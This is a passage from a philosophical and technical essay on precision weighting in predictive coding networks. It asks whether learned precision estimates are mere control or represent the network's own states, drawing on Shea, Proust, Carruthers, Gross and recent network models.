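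In practice, the precision keeps changing because each new error shifts it slightly. It can also rise too high. According to Bogacz, Friston kept the estimated variance at 1 or above because the error units settle very slowly when the variance is close to zero and do not settle at all when it is zero.

The mean squared error includes systematic errors as well as random noise. If a network's predictions were always 2 too low and the noise around them had a variance of 1, the mean squared error would again be 5 and the precision 0.2. As the network gradually corrected its predictions, the precision would rise to 1. A low precision therefore shows that the predictions have been inaccurate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

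### When the noise changes between trials

In the pixel-box example, the monkey did best to decline whenever its signal, *x*, was within 0.31 of zero. That cutoff assumed noise with a constant standard deviation, σ, of 1. Suppose σ is 1 on some trials and 2 on others, and the monkey gets a signal of 0.8. Declining is still worth 0.3, and the signal still averages +1 for dense boxes and −1 for sparse ones.

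| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Average value of answering | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Best choice | answer | decline |
| Unweighted signal, *x* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Choice with a cutoff of 0.31 on *x* | answer | answer |
| Weighted signal, π*x* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Choice with a cutoff of 0.31 on π*x* | answer | decline |

The unweighted cutoff gives the wrong choice on the noisier trial because the signal is the same on both. The weighted cutoff gives the right choice on both. With π = 1/σ², the earlier formula for the monkey's chance of being right becomes

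P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2π|*x*|)).

The chance of being right therefore depends only on the product π|*x*|, so a single cutoff on that product works at every level of noise. If the network predicts a box exactly on the boundary, *x* is its prediction error and π*x* is the precision-weighted error.

The unweighted rule gets worse as the noise increases. At σ = 1 the monkey declines 15 per cent of the boxes. At σ = 2 it should decline 42 per cent, but with the same cutoff on *x* it declines only 11 per cent, because the noise often pushes the signal far from the boundary, as it did after long delays in the simulation by Jozefowiez and his colleagues. This mistake reduces the monkey's earnings only slightly, from about 0.45 per trial with the weighted cutoff to 0.41 with the unweighted one. An animal could do fairly well without tracking the noise, so how often it declines is a better test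 of whether it tracks the noise than how much it earns.

The weighted cutoff also needs the right precision, which is the inverse of the noise variance within each kind of box. If the network learned its precision from errors around the boundary, those errors would also include the distance from the boundary to an average dense or sparse box, so the mean squared error would be 1 + σ². The precisions would then be 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.25, and no single cutoff would be right for both levels of noise. The network could avoid this by learning from errors around the average dense or sparse box, once feedback had shown which kind the box was.

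### Fixed, slowly learned and input-dependent precision

Weighting the signal helps with changing noise only if the precision changes too. In some networks, the designer fixes the precision, usually at 1. A precision of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, so the network makes the same mistake on noisy trials as it would without weighting.

A network can also learn its precision slowly from its errors. For example, it might keep a running average of its squared errors and move the average 1 per cent of the way towards each new one. If σ suddenly rises from 1 to 2, the average should rise from 1 to 4. After ten trials it has typically reached only about 1.29, which gives a precision of 0.78. A signal of 0.8 then has a weighted value of 0.62, and the monkey still answers. The weighted value takes about 75 trials to fall below 0.31.

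A faster average would adapt sooner but fluctuate more. Even when σ is 2, 38 per cent of errors are smaller than 1, so a network that used only the last error or two would often set its precision far too high.

Input-dependent precision can change on the first trial, because the network computes it from its current activity. For example, one unit might be active in daylight and another at dusk. If the connection from the daylight unit gives a precision of 1 and the connection from the dusk unit gives 0.25, the precision drops as soon as the light fades. The network has to learn these connections from past errors, but after that it can change the precision without waiting for new errors.

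This works only if something in the network's activity changes along with the noise. Dusk changes what the animal sees, but tiredness may not. A tired monkey's precision could drop at once only if its tiredness, or some change it causes in processing, affected the units that set the precision.

Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, draw a related distinction between estimating precision from the bottom up, as the inverse of the variance in a system's samples, and adjusting it from the top down in contexts where the system anticipates a change. Millidge and colleagues point out that minimising F explains the bottom-up kind much better. It makes precision track the actual variance of the signal, and researchers usually assume that this happens as slowly as connections change. But attention, which many researchers explain as precision weighting, can shift very quickly and depends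 on context. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain might hold expectations about precision and update them with the variance it observes, though they say much of the mathematics remains to be worked out.

### Second-order errors in the circuit of Granier and colleagues

*Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (Granier, Petrovici and colleagues, 2024) models input-dependent precision across a whole hierarchy of brain areas. Each area sends the area below it a prediction and the precision of that prediction, which the paper calls confidence. It computes both from its current activity, but through separate sets of connections. For example, an area can predict trees with high precision when it represents a forest and with low precision when it represents a city neighbourhood.

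The lower area then computes two errors. One is the ordinary prediction error, weighted by its precision. The other is the second-order error,

δ = ½(1/π − ε²),

which compares the squared error to expect at that precision with the squared error that occurred. This is the same quantity that changed the precision in the one-variable case. At a precision of 0.2, the expected squared error is 5. An error of 1 or −1 gives a δ of 2, and an error of 3 or −3 gives a δ of −2. If these four errors are equally common, δ averages zero, which shows that the precision is right.

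Each connection that carries precision changes in proportion to the second-order error δ and to the activity of the unit it comes from. A surprisingly large error in the forest therefore lowers the precision for forests without changing the precision for cities, as long as different units represent the two. Granier and colleagues simulated two areas with 100 units each and found that the connections learned the correct variance for each of several classes of input. They had to add a rule that keeps these connections positive, because a precision cannot be negative.

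The second-order error also travels up the hierarchy and changes what the higher area represents. Granier and colleagues tested this with a very small network that sorted points into two classes, both centred on zero. In one task, one class had a variance of 3 in each direction and the other a variance of one-third. Both classes predict the same average, so a point has the same ordinary error whichever class it belongs to, and the classes differ only in how large an error they predict.

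Calculating F along one dimension shows how this helps. For a point at 2, F is about 1.2 for the wide class and 5.5 for the narrow one, so the wide class fits better. For a point at 0.2, F is about 0.56 for the wide class and −0.49 for the narrow one, so the narrow class fits better. The network could sort the points when it used second-order errors, but not when it followed the standard predictive coding equations. The standard version also had no precision weighting, but weighting alone would not have helped, because ordinary errors travel upwards through connections that encode the average of each class, and here both averages are zero.

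In another simulation, Granier and colleagues varied the reliability of both the prior and the data from one context to the next, and concluded that weighting by current precision was valuable. But they gave the network the correct precision connections in advance, so the simulation tested how well it could use precision, not whether it could learn it.

They also propose where in the cortex these computations might happen. Cells in layer 6, the deepest layer, would hold an area's representation and send its predictions and precisions to the area below. In layer 3, nearer the surface, one group of cells would compute the weighted errors and another the second-order errors. Inhibitory cells called basket cells would measure the size of the ordinary error, and the second-order cells would compare this with the precision sent from the area above. Other inhibitory cells would do the weighting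 by turning the error cells' responses up or down.

The evidence for this circuit is indirect. In rodents, the inhibitory cells that would carry precision become more active as a stimulus repeats, which fits with the animal's predictions becoming more reliable. Granier and colleagues suggest that the second-order errors are carried by a class of cells near the surface of the cortex that had no known function.

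### Precision in current networks

Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* that the large majority of predictive coding networks built for machine learning fix the precision matrix to the identity. This gives every error a precision of 1 and treats the errors as uncorrelated. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses the identity matrix and cites several earlier papers that did the same. The 2025 memory model also uses it in every layer, even though its description explains what a low precision would do. According to Baskakovs and colleagues, networks that do learn their precision usually learn it slowly.

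In a network with fixed precision, the weighted error is just the error. Such a network has no estimate of its own reliability, so we cannot ask what that estimate represents.

In some networks, the weights on errors change and control how much influence each error has, but they do not estimate how reliable the errors are. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) proposes precisions that vary from one step of inference to the next. It also describes the strength of the training signal at the output as a kind of precision, but that strength can be negative, so it cannot be the inverse of a variance.

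Baskakovs and colleagues built a network that updates the precision of each unit along with its activity. To their knowledge, no earlier deep predictive coding network had inferred its precisions in this way as it ran. But in the basic version, the size of the errors has no effect on the precision, which settles at a value that depends on the network's structure.

To make the precision respond to errors, they give each ordinary unit a second unit that tracks how changeable its value is. Squared errors change this second unit's activity, *v*. Leaving out a constant, the precision of the next prediction is then

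1/(1/π + exp(*v*)).

If π is 1 and *v* is 1.1, the second unit adds a variance of about 3, and the precision falls to 0.25.

Baskakovs and colleagues switched this mechanism off for their main tests, in which the networks classified small pictures of clothing. With eight hidden layers of 32 units, their network got 86.4 per cent right, compared with 59.3 per cent for a standard predictive coding network and 87.4 per cent for one trained by backpropagation, the usual method in machine learning. The improvement over standard predictive coding therefore cannot be due to precision that responds to errors.

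They tested that kind of precision on a small artificial task, in which the networks sorted points on four spiral arms into two classes. With six layers, both the fixed and the error-driven versions learned the task within 20 passes through the data. The fixed version did better with both six and sixteen layers. In the error-driven version, the precisions rose by several orders of magnitude, and much further in some layers than in others. This made the weighted errors steadier but unbalanced the learning between layers. A learning rule designed to correct the imbalance only partly did so.

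## Reading precision as control or as procedural monitoring

The philosopher Andy Clark writes in *Putting predictive processing, body, and world together again* that precision estimation has "a kind of meta-representational feel", because anyone who estimates precision is in effect estimating how uncertain her own representations of the world are. He then compares precision to a volume control on the error signals. A volume control doesn't need to represent anything, so on his account precision could be mere control.

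Clark's reason assumes that the uncertainty belongs to our representations. Ransom and Fazelpour (2020), in *The Many Faces of Attention*, explain the same quantity in terms of noise in the world. In their example, a friend's story is easier to follow in a deserted café than at a noisy party. A listener at the party could learn either that voices are unclear there or that she hears badly there, and her precision estimate would be the same in both cases.

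Variance is a second-order quantity in the statistical sense, because it involves squares, but philosophers often call precision estimation "second-order inference", which makes it sound metarepresentational. If an almanac gives a town's average July temperature as 18 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3, both figures are about the weather. Carruthers and Williams warn of a similar ambiguity in "higher-order", since one process can be higher than another simply by controlling it.

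Precision is the inverse variance of *errors*, so the comparison with the almanac is not quite fair. If a forecaster's predictions for the town are typically wrong by 3 degrees, that figure is partly about her forecasts, because she could reduce it with a better method even if the weather stayed just as variable. A network's precision is more like the forecaster's figure than the almanac's, so the fact that precision is "second-order" in the statistical sense doesn't show that it is only about the world.

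### Signal strength and gatekeeping in a network

Nobody designed the threshold model or Carruthers's gatekeeper with predictive coding in mind, so the comparisons here are inferences from how each mechanism works. Signal strength corresponds most closely to the precision-weighted error. In the simple threshold model, a monkey declines a box because it looks middling. When precision varies, this explanation is incomplete, because the same signal can lead the monkey to answer or decline, depending on the noise.

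The weighted signal can still be about the box. According to the formula for the monkey's chance of being right, 2π*x* is the log odds that the box is dense. A weighted signal of 0.8 gives odds of about 5 to 1, and one of 0.2 gives about 3 to 2. A first-order theorist can therefore say that the product of precision and signal represents the world, but this doesn't tell us what precision represents on its own.

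The weighted error equals the weighted signal only while the network predicts a box exactly on the boundary, so it stops matching signal strength once the network starts to revise its prediction. If the prediction moves from 0 to 0.8, the error falls from 0.8 to 0, but the evidence that the box is dense is as strong as before. If the error is still large after the network has settled, its prediction doesn't fully account for the input, which is little reason to answer. So a cutoff for declining would have to apply to the first error or to the settled estimate.

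Gatekeeping seems to correspond to very low precision. Clark describes it as a form of gating when errors have such low precision that they have little or no effect on later processing. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it seems to move at a constant speed through her visual field. In Clark's account, errors about the ball's apparent acceleration get high precision, and nearly all other errors get low precision.

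But a gatekeeper compares plans, while precision scales one signal. In the earlier example, the gate stopped plans with strengths of 0.55 and 0.45 because the lead was less than 0.3. If a low precision multiplies both strengths by 0.1, they become 0.055 and 0.045. "Dense" is still ahead, so an animal that acts on its strongest plan will press it unless a separate mechanism measures the lead and stops it. Low precision could trigger that mechanism, but it wouldn't compare the plans itself. Even on an easy box, it would shrink strengths of 0.83 and 0.17 to 0.083 and 0.017, which would bring the lead below 0.3.

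The effects on behaviour also differ. A closed gate makes the animal stop and look for information, whereas low precision makes a network rely more on what it already expects. For example, drivers tend to speed up in fog (Gross, *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*), whereas a gatekeeper would make them hesitate. Low contrast makes movement look slower, and a well-known explanation is that the visual system expects slow speeds and relies more on this expectation when the signal is poor.

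Ransom and Fazelpour report a proposal that matches the gatekeeper more closely, in which the brain chooses among competing plans by their expected precision. This process compares plans, but it selects one where Carruthers's gatekeeper would hold both back.

### The argument from attention

A first-order theorist can also argue from attention, without matching precision to any of the mechanisms proposed for animals:

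1. Attention controls perception without being about it.
2. Optimising precision is a form of attention.
3. Therefore, optimising precision controls perception without being about it.

The first premise comes from Carruthers and Williams, who use attention as an example of a process that controls another without representing it. The second comes from Feldman and Friston's 2010 theory of attention, which equates attention with precision optimisation, though the argument needs only the weaker claim that all precision optimisation is attention. The conclusion is an inference from the two premises.

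Ransom and Fazelpour explain how the theory works. Suppose someone has learned that an arrow on a screen shows where an object will appear. When the arrow points to the bottom right corner, her brain expects errors from that corner to be reliable and gives them more weight, so she sees the object sooner. A sudden bang attracts attention because sensory noise usually changes slowly and by small amounts, so the brain treats an abrupt, large error as precise.

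Carruthers and Williams support the first premise mainly by saying that no one thinks attention is metacognition, and that no one should. But the second premise, if true, could give people a reason to change their minds, just as chemical analysis gave people a reason to think water was a compound. If attention involves estimating how reliable one's own signals are, some attention may be about those signals.

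Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) accept in *Metacognitive Feelings* that attention can count as metacognition in a broad sense. Anyone who thinks precision estimates are about the system's own signals can therefore use the second premise to argue that some attention is metarepresentational. The theory of attention favours neither side unless we already know whether attention is ever about perception.

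### Objections to the theory of attention

Ransom and Fazelpour argue that the theory leaves out some kinds of attention and includes things that aren't attention. Only the second objection directly threatens the argument, which depends on all precision optimisation being attention but not on all attention being precision optimisation.

They think it leaves out, for example, attention to possible danger. A hiker in the Pacific Northwest who hears a rustle in a bush should expect the error it causes to be noise, since the rustle is most likely the wind or a bird. But she ought to pay attention anyway, because it could be a cougar. Precision measures how reliable a signal is, not how harmful a mistake would be. For the same reason, a network's precision could help a monkey estimate its chance of being right, but Carruthers's risk appraisal would also need to include the time-out.

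Search raises a different problem. *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, an earlier version of Ransom and Fazelpour's argument, gives the example of someone who has lost her keys. She has no reason to expect precise errors from any particular place. If she tests the hypothesis "these are my keys" on everything she sees, everything except the keys will produce large errors, so the theory predicts that she will attend to the wrong things. Clark replies, using the example of a four-leaf clover, that the brain can give more weight to errors about the clover's shape, detect it provisionally and then look there. Ransom and Fazelpour answer that the theory still has to explain the provisional detection.

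Voluntary attention may matter more to the argument than they suggest. In 2017, they and Christopher Mole argued that deciding to look at an office wall makes signals from the wall more precise, but deciding to look at a bit of lint would do the same for signals from the lint, so expected precision can't explain why someone attends to one and not the other. Clark replied that predictive coding treats a desire as a belief that action can make true, so whatever produces the desire to attend to the wall also produces the matching expectation.

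Ransom and Fazelpour find this reply unconvincing for cases where someone shifts her attention without moving her eyes. Suppose she keeps looking at a page but decides to attend to a lamp at the edge of her vision. She can already see the lamp, so the belief she has to make true must be something like "I am attending to the lamp". They doubt that it makes sense to expect precise errors about this. The belief is also about her own attention, which is a further difficulty they do not raise. If Clark's defence needs such beliefs, it protects the second premise but makes some attention depend on metarepresentation.

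Ransom and Fazelpour use illusions that combine the senses to argue that the theory counts too much as attention. In the McGurk effect, people hear "ba" while watching lips that form "ga", and they usually report hearing "da". Predictive coding explains this by saying that the brain gives more weight to the lip movements than to the sound. Ransom and Fazelpour argue that if weight were attention, listeners would be attending less to the sound and it should seem quieter, but listeners mishear it at full volume. This assumes that a voice sounds quieter when we attend to it less, which is not obvious.

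Their other example, the rubber hand illusion, is more convincing. An experimenter strokes a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, until the rubber hand feels like the participant's own. Predictive coding attributes this to a low weight on her sense of where her real arm is. But the illusion is so strange that she may be attending to the position of her arm more than usual.

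Ransom and Fazelpour consider the reply that attention works only at higher levels of the hierarchy, after the senses have been combined. This would separate attention from precision weighting at the lower levels, so the argument from attention would not apply there. Proust and Nagel do not count the combination of the senses as metacognitive, but their reasons do not depend on identifying it with attention.

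### Estimating a weight and applying one

Bowman and colleagues objected in 2013 that the brain has to attend to something before attention can increase precision. If so, higher precision results from attention and can't explain it. Ransom and Fazelpour answer that this objection partly confuses the *expectation* of precision, which guides attention, with the weighting that follows.

The argument from attention is vulnerable to the same confusion. Suppose a sound engineer turns down a microphone because she thinks it is crackling. The slider's position controls the microphone's volume but isn't about the microphone. Her judgement is about the microphone, and it could be wrong. Carruthers and Williams's premise is plausible for the part of precision optimisation that corresponds to the slider. But precision optimisation also includes whatever corresponds to the engineer's judgement, and they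 need a further reason to say that this part isn't about the signal either.

Perhaps estimating a weight needn't involve anything like her judgement. A manufacturer might soften a car's suspension for a country with bad roads. The setting suits the roads, but the suspension probably doesn't represent them. Slow learning might adjust a network's precision in much the same way. It is harder to deny representation in a car with a sensor that measures how far the wheels move and constantly adjusts the suspension. The sensor's reading can be wrong, and it depends on both the road and the car. Input-dependent precision is more like this second car, because the network computes a new value from its current activity.

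### Gross on attitude and content

A first-order theorist could also say that precision is part of *how* a network represents something rather than what it represents. Gross gives a similar account of uncertainty in perception. If a person is 70 per cent confident that it is cold, the probability is part of her attitude, whereas if she believes that there is a 70 per cent chance that it is cold, it is part of the content of her belief. A belief about a probability requires the concept of probability, but being more or less confident does not, so young children and some animals may have only degrees of confidence.

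Gross asks whether perception could have a similar distinction. In a 2015 experiment by van Bergen and colleagues, people in a brain scanner judged the orientation of striped patches. The experimenters used activity in the visual cortex to estimate how precisely the cortex encoded the orientation on each trial. People's answers varied less when the encoding was more precise, even among trials with the same orientation.

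The philosopher Ned Block objects that being sensitive to something doesn't amount to representing it. The roots of pea plants grow differently depending on how much the soil's nutrients vary, but most people would hesitate to say the plants represent this variability. Gross replies that the objection loses its force if the uncertainty belongs to the attitude. What a state does determines its attitude, so if a perceptual state functions as a less confident one, nothing else has to represent its uncertainty.

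Carruthers's gatekeeper already relies on graded attitudes, because the strength of a monkey's belief affects the monkey's behavior without being part of the belief's content. Gross's proposal extends this idea from an animal's beliefs to states within perception. It can also describe the vivid memory image, which made a monkey more likely to take the test even though nothing represented its vividness.

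Applying Gross's idea to a predictive coding network is a further inference. In the example of the animal judging the size of food, the sensory state's content would be that the light has an intensity of 2, and its precision would be how far the network relies on that reading. Precision differs from a degree of belief in Carruthers's sense, which depends on what the evidence favours as well as on how reliable it is. When the signal in the pixel-box example is exactly zero, the monkey should be 50 per cent confident that the box is dense, however precise the signal is.

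Gross leaves open whether perceptual uncertainty belongs to attitude or content. He discusses one consideration from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whether the same vehicle can occur with different attitudes. A network's precision seems to meet this condition, because the unit that holds the light reading can stay at 2 whether the variance is 1 or 10.

It also matters whether a single state has to assign different probabilities to different parts of its content, as when someone is sure of an object's colour but not its shape. If it does, the probabilities seem to belong to the content. A network can have a precision of 4 for errors about colour and 0.25 for errors about shape, but each precision applies to a separate error. This is more like two beliefs held with different confidence than one belief about two probabilities.

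A precision can also be right or wrong, since the errors may be larger or smaller than it implies. This may not show that precision has content of its own, because someone's confidence can be well or badly calibrated too, and it doesn't follow that she has any beliefs about her calibration.

The attitude reading is least convincing for Granier and colleagues' circuit. Each area sends precision to the area below through separate connections, and a second-order error then corrects the precision. It would be odd for a degree of confidence to have its own predictions and errors but not be part of what the network represents. The attitude reading fits better when precision is only the strength of a connection.

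### Precision as a cue about processing

If Proust is right that animals monitor the vehicle and not the content, precision might be one of the cues they use. This too is an inference, but several features support it. A network learns its precision from squared errors, so errors of +3 and −3 lower it equally, although one means the box was denser than predicted and the other that it was sparser. Granier and colleagues' second-order error is also somewhat like Proust's comparator, because it compares an expected value with an observed one. And the network uses precision to regulate the same errors it learned that precision from, as Proust's causal contiguity requires.

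However, precision is a narrower cue than the ones Proust describes, which include how quickly and coherently the brain processes something. If a network updates its precision only after settling, its precision doesn't reflect how long settling took. It would be the same after 10 steps or 100 if the final errors were the same size.

Proust's later work gives more importance to the rate of progress. Pliushch, in *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, summarises Proust's proposal that a metacognitive feeling is positive when someone approaches a cognitive goal faster than expected, negative when they approach it more slowly, and neutral when they progress exactly as expected. Pliushch suggests restating this in terms of predictive coding. A positive feeling might arise when the system reaches its goal, or a state that leads to it, from a state that made this unlikely.

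### Metacognitive feelings as predictions about error

Fernández Velasco and Loev develop a full theory of this kind. They propose that a metacognitive feeling is more positive the faster the brain expects prediction errors to shrink, and negative if it expects them to grow. Their theory differs slightly from Proust's proposal. If someone's errors are shrinking at exactly the rate she expected, her feeling should be neutral according to Proust but positive according to Fernández Velasco and Loev.

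They illustrate the theory with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most people find it confusing until they get the hint "parachute". Then it suddenly makes sense and they feel better. In the theory, confusion is an expectation that errors in understanding the sentence will grow, and the hint reverses this expectation.

The brain bases such expectations on how its errors are currently changing, properties of the stimulus, and bodily signals such as the heartbeat. In one experiment they cite, Goldinger and Hansen vibrated people's seats during a recognition test, too gently for them to notice. The vibration made people more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. This supports the claim that bodily cues influence feelings of familiarity, though it doesn't show that the brain uses those cues to predict errors.

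A feeling also guides what someone does next. If she is trying to remember the capital of Nepal and feels that she knows it, she is more likely to keep searching her memory or to picture a map. If she still can't find the name, her brain stops expecting its errors to shrink, and the feeling fades or turns into the unpleasant sense of having the word on the tip of her tongue.

The theory involves precision because expectations about precision imply expectations about how quickly errors will shrink. A more precise error moves the prediction further at each step, so it shrinks faster if nothing opposes it. However, a small, precise error can shrink as fast as a large, imprecise one, so the rate doesn't determine the precision.

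A network with a precision also does not automatically represent the rate at which its errors will change. A car's speed and the distance it has left to travel together imply when it will arrive, but nothing in the car has to calculate the arrival time. A network would need a further state, one that predicts how its errors will change, to have what Fernández Velasco and Loev identify with a feeling.

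Fernández Velasco and Loev count it as an advantage that a single process, precision weighting, explains both decisions and confidence. But experimenters can sometimes change people's confidence without changing their accuracy. The theory explains this by allowing the brain to weight the same information differently for a decision and for the feeling of confidence about it. The brain would then do the same kind of computation twice, with different weights, which is not much simpler than having a second mechanism.

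### Could a network meet Proust's conditions?

Proust requires that monitoring serve an informational goal and that the agent be able to choose whether to use the feeling. Reducing prediction errors might count as an informational goal for a network that classifies pictures of clothing, if having that function is enough. But someone trying to remember a name can give up or ask a friend, whereas the network can only settle. It also multiplies every error by its precision automatically, much as the brain does when it combines the senses, and Proust doesn't count that combining as metacognition. An ordinary predictive coding network therefore doesn't meet her conditions, even if it estimates its precision very well.

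A designer could give the network an alternative to answering and a criterion for choosing it. The network might be able to request another picture when its weighted signal was weak, and learn from the results when this was worthwhile. Fernández Velasco and Loev describe a simulation by Sandved-Smith and colleagues that is a step towards giving an agent a cognitive goal. The simulated agent performs a task that requires focused attention. Its attention wanders and then returns to the task, much as people's attention does when they meditate.

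None of this gives a network conscious feelings, which Proust also requires. Fernández Velasco and Loev agree that metacognitive feelings are conscious. They identify these feelings with expected rather than actual changes in error, partly because predictive processing theorists usually take conscious experience to consist of predictions. But even if every feeling is a prediction, a network could predict how its errors will change without feeling anything.

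Proust argued that procedural metacognition requires consciousness because a conscious feeling gives an animal a single scale for success, effort and risk. A network can compare these using ordinary numbers, so her argument gives no reason to think that a network needs feelings to monitor itself. If she still requires feelings, no network without them could have procedural metacognition, however well it used its precision to decide when to look again.

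## The case that precision estimates represent the network's own states

A network can fail Proust's conditions for metacognition and still represent some of its own states. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) gives the fullest argument that a simple learning signal does this, claiming that certain midbrain signals represent errors in the brain's own expectations of reward. Researchers have found these signals in people, monkeys and rodents, and perhaps in insects. If Shea is right, metarepresentation is far more common than the dispute about opting out suggests, and a network's precision might be another case of it.

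### Shea's argument about reward

The signals come from neurons that release dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a reward, such as a squirt of fruit juice, about a second after a cue. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that shares its title with Shea's paper, describes the results. When the juice came without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When it followed the cue, they fired after the cue and did not react to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, they fired after the cue, and then their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due. The neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward a monkey gets and the reward it expected, because neurons that simply registered reward would have responded to the expected juice too.

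Suppose a monkey expects 5 drops of juice from pressing a lever and gets 8. With *r* as the reward and *V* as the stored expectation, the reward prediction error is

ε = *r* − *V* = 8 − 5 = 3.

The brain then moves *V* by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is 0.1, *V* rises to 5.3. If the monkey had expected 10 drops, the same 8 drops would have given an error of −2, and *V* would have fallen to 9.8.

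Shea counts a state as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. In the blog post's example, a remark about which printer produced a price tag is about a representation, but its correctness doesn't depend on the price on the tag. A remark that the price is lower than last week's does depend on it, so that remark is a metarepresentation. Shea thinks the dopamine signal is one too, because it has the content that the stored expectation of 5 is too low by 3. He also gives it a second content, an instruction to raise the expectation in proportion. Neither content requires the monkey to have a concept of expectation.

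A first-order theorist will look for a content about the world that explains the signal's role equally well. Shea discusses this way of deflating a metarepresentational reading, including what Proust and Carruthers say about metacognitive feelings. His test for content suggests why the strategy is harder to apply to reward errors. The signal can't just mean that there is a lot of juice, since 8 drops can produce either a positive or a negative error. It might mean that there are 3 drops more than the lever usually brings. But suppose the lever brings 8 drops on average and the monkey wrongly expects 5. The monkey gets 8, which is the usual amount, and the error is still 3. On the first-order reading this signal is false, even though it moves the expectation in the right direction just when the monkey most needs to correct it.

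A better first-order reading uses the fact that, with this learning rule, *V* is in effect a weighted average of past rewards. The signal could then mean "3 drops more than that average", which is about the monkey's history of juice. This reading differs from Shea's only if something other than past rewards alters *V*, such as an inborn starting value or a disturbance in the brain. In those cases the signal still corrects *V*, but it is true only on Shea's reading. These cases favour his reading, but they are too few to settle the matter alone.

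Shea's test is close to Proust's definition, so the dopamine signal would count as a metarepresentation for her too, although it doesn't nest and supports no free inference. Proust would have to reject the content Shea assigns to the signal, or accept that some metarepresentations are as simple as the monitoring she contrasts with them. Shea has since argued that procedural metacognition is more than first-order but needs no concepts of the mental.

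### From reward to prediction errors in general

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend the argument to predictive coding. They use Ruth Millikan's theory of representation, in which a signal gets its content from the job that its sender and receiver have come to do together through evolution, learning or design. In a predictive coding network, a lower layer sends an error signal to the layer above, which revises its activity in response. Pain and Mann conclude that the error signal represents how far off the last prediction was, because the revision improves later predictions only if the signal reflects this.

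Shea's model stores an expectation as a single number, whereas a layer in their account contains a model of many causes and effects. They therefore take the error to be about the prediction rather than the model that produced it. Unexpected rain, for example, shows that a forecast was wrong but not which part of the forecaster's model was at fault.

Pain and Mann consider the objection that the account gets the order wrong. Error signals make the models accurate, but a metarepresentation needs an existing representation to be about. They reply that a model gets its content by resembling the structure of the world, as a map does, and errors only help to keep it accurate. A map with a misplaced road, for example, still represents the area before anyone corrects it.

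Pain and Mann's main example complicates the conclusion. In it, a person wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes for an intruder. They treat both the predictions and the prediction errors as being about what is in the room. An error could be about both the room and the prediction, but then finding metarepresentational content in a signal doesn't show that it lacks first-order content.

### From an error to its precision

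Precision scales an error, while the dopamine signal corrects a stored value. In a network that learns its precision, the precision is itself a stored value, which the second-order error corrects. Precision therefore plays the same role in the network as *V* does in the monkey, and Shea treats *V* as first-order. Applied directly to the network, his argument would show that the second-order error represents the precision as too high or too low, but not what the precision itself represents.

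Whether a precision estimate represents the network's own states depends on what the stored value is an expectation of. *V* is an expectation of juice, which is part of the world. The inverse of a learned precision is an expectation of squared prediction error. If an error has the content that Pain and Mann give it, a precision of 0.2 means that predictions of this kind are typically off by about 2.2, the square root of 5. A prediction can be off only because it has content, so this reading passes Shea's test.

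Biased predictions give some reason to think that precision represents how far the network's predictions miss, rather than only the noise. The network whose predictions were always 2 too low learned a precision of 0.2, although the noise had a variance of only 1. That value is correct if precision represents how far the predictions miss. If it represents only the noise, the correct value is 1, and the learning rule drives the network away from it. A first-order theorist can answer that precision is supposed to represent the noise and that bias makes it misrepresent the noise, just as bias distorts many measurements. But more training would not move the estimate away from 0.2, so the theorist would need a reason other than the learning rule to call it a mistake.

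The instruction that Shea finds in the dopamine signal is harder to find in precision. A reward error indicates which way to change an expectation and by how much. Precision gives no direction, so any instruction it contains must be something like "let this error count for a fifth of its size". A mechanism can follow that instruction without access to what the error is about, so this half of the content is no more than the volume control that Clark described.

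A first-order theorist can also say what precision contributes. Shea (2014), in *Neural signalling of probabilistic vectors*, considers neural signals that represent the probabilities of states of the world. In the example of the animal judging the size of its food, a light reading of 2 with a precision of 1 could mean that the light's intensity is between 1 and 3 with a probability of about 68 per cent. With a precision of 0.25, the range with the same probability would be 0 to 4. The precision then helps to describe the light without mentioning the animal. This account works well when the predictions are unbiased. When they are biased, the range is centred in the wrong place or is wider than the noise requires, and the theorist has to treat the learned value as an error.

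### Whether prediction errors are representations

The metarepresentational reading of precision relies on prediction errors having content. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, argues that they are evaluations, which are about something without representing it. She starts from Brian Skyrms's theory that the content of a signal is the way it changes probabilities. Suppose fire and rain are equally likely until smoke appears, and smoke raises the probability of fire to 0.9 and lowers that of rain to 0.1. The content of the smoke signal is then a pair of numbers, one for each state:

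log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that an animal needs to know how the world probably is, and has no use for how much the probabilities have changed. Figdor replies that this overlooks how a sender can save effort by leaving out what the receiver could have predicted. For example, a receiver that already gives fire a probability of 0.5 needs to learn only that the probability has risen by a factor of 1.8. Prediction errors serve a system in this way, and Figdor thinks they have their own purpose and standard of success.

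A mark of 6 out of 10 on an essay is perhaps comparable, since it measures the essay against a standard, may prompt the student to revise it, and can be unfair. Still, a damaged error unit that signalled 3 when the true difference was 1 would look very much like misrepresentation, and Figdor can avoid calling it that only by applying her separate standard for evaluations. If she is right, an estimate of the size of an evaluation would not be a representation of a representation, which rules out one route to the metarepresentational reading. But she accepts that there are representational states, and if predictions are among them, precision could still be about their accuracy.

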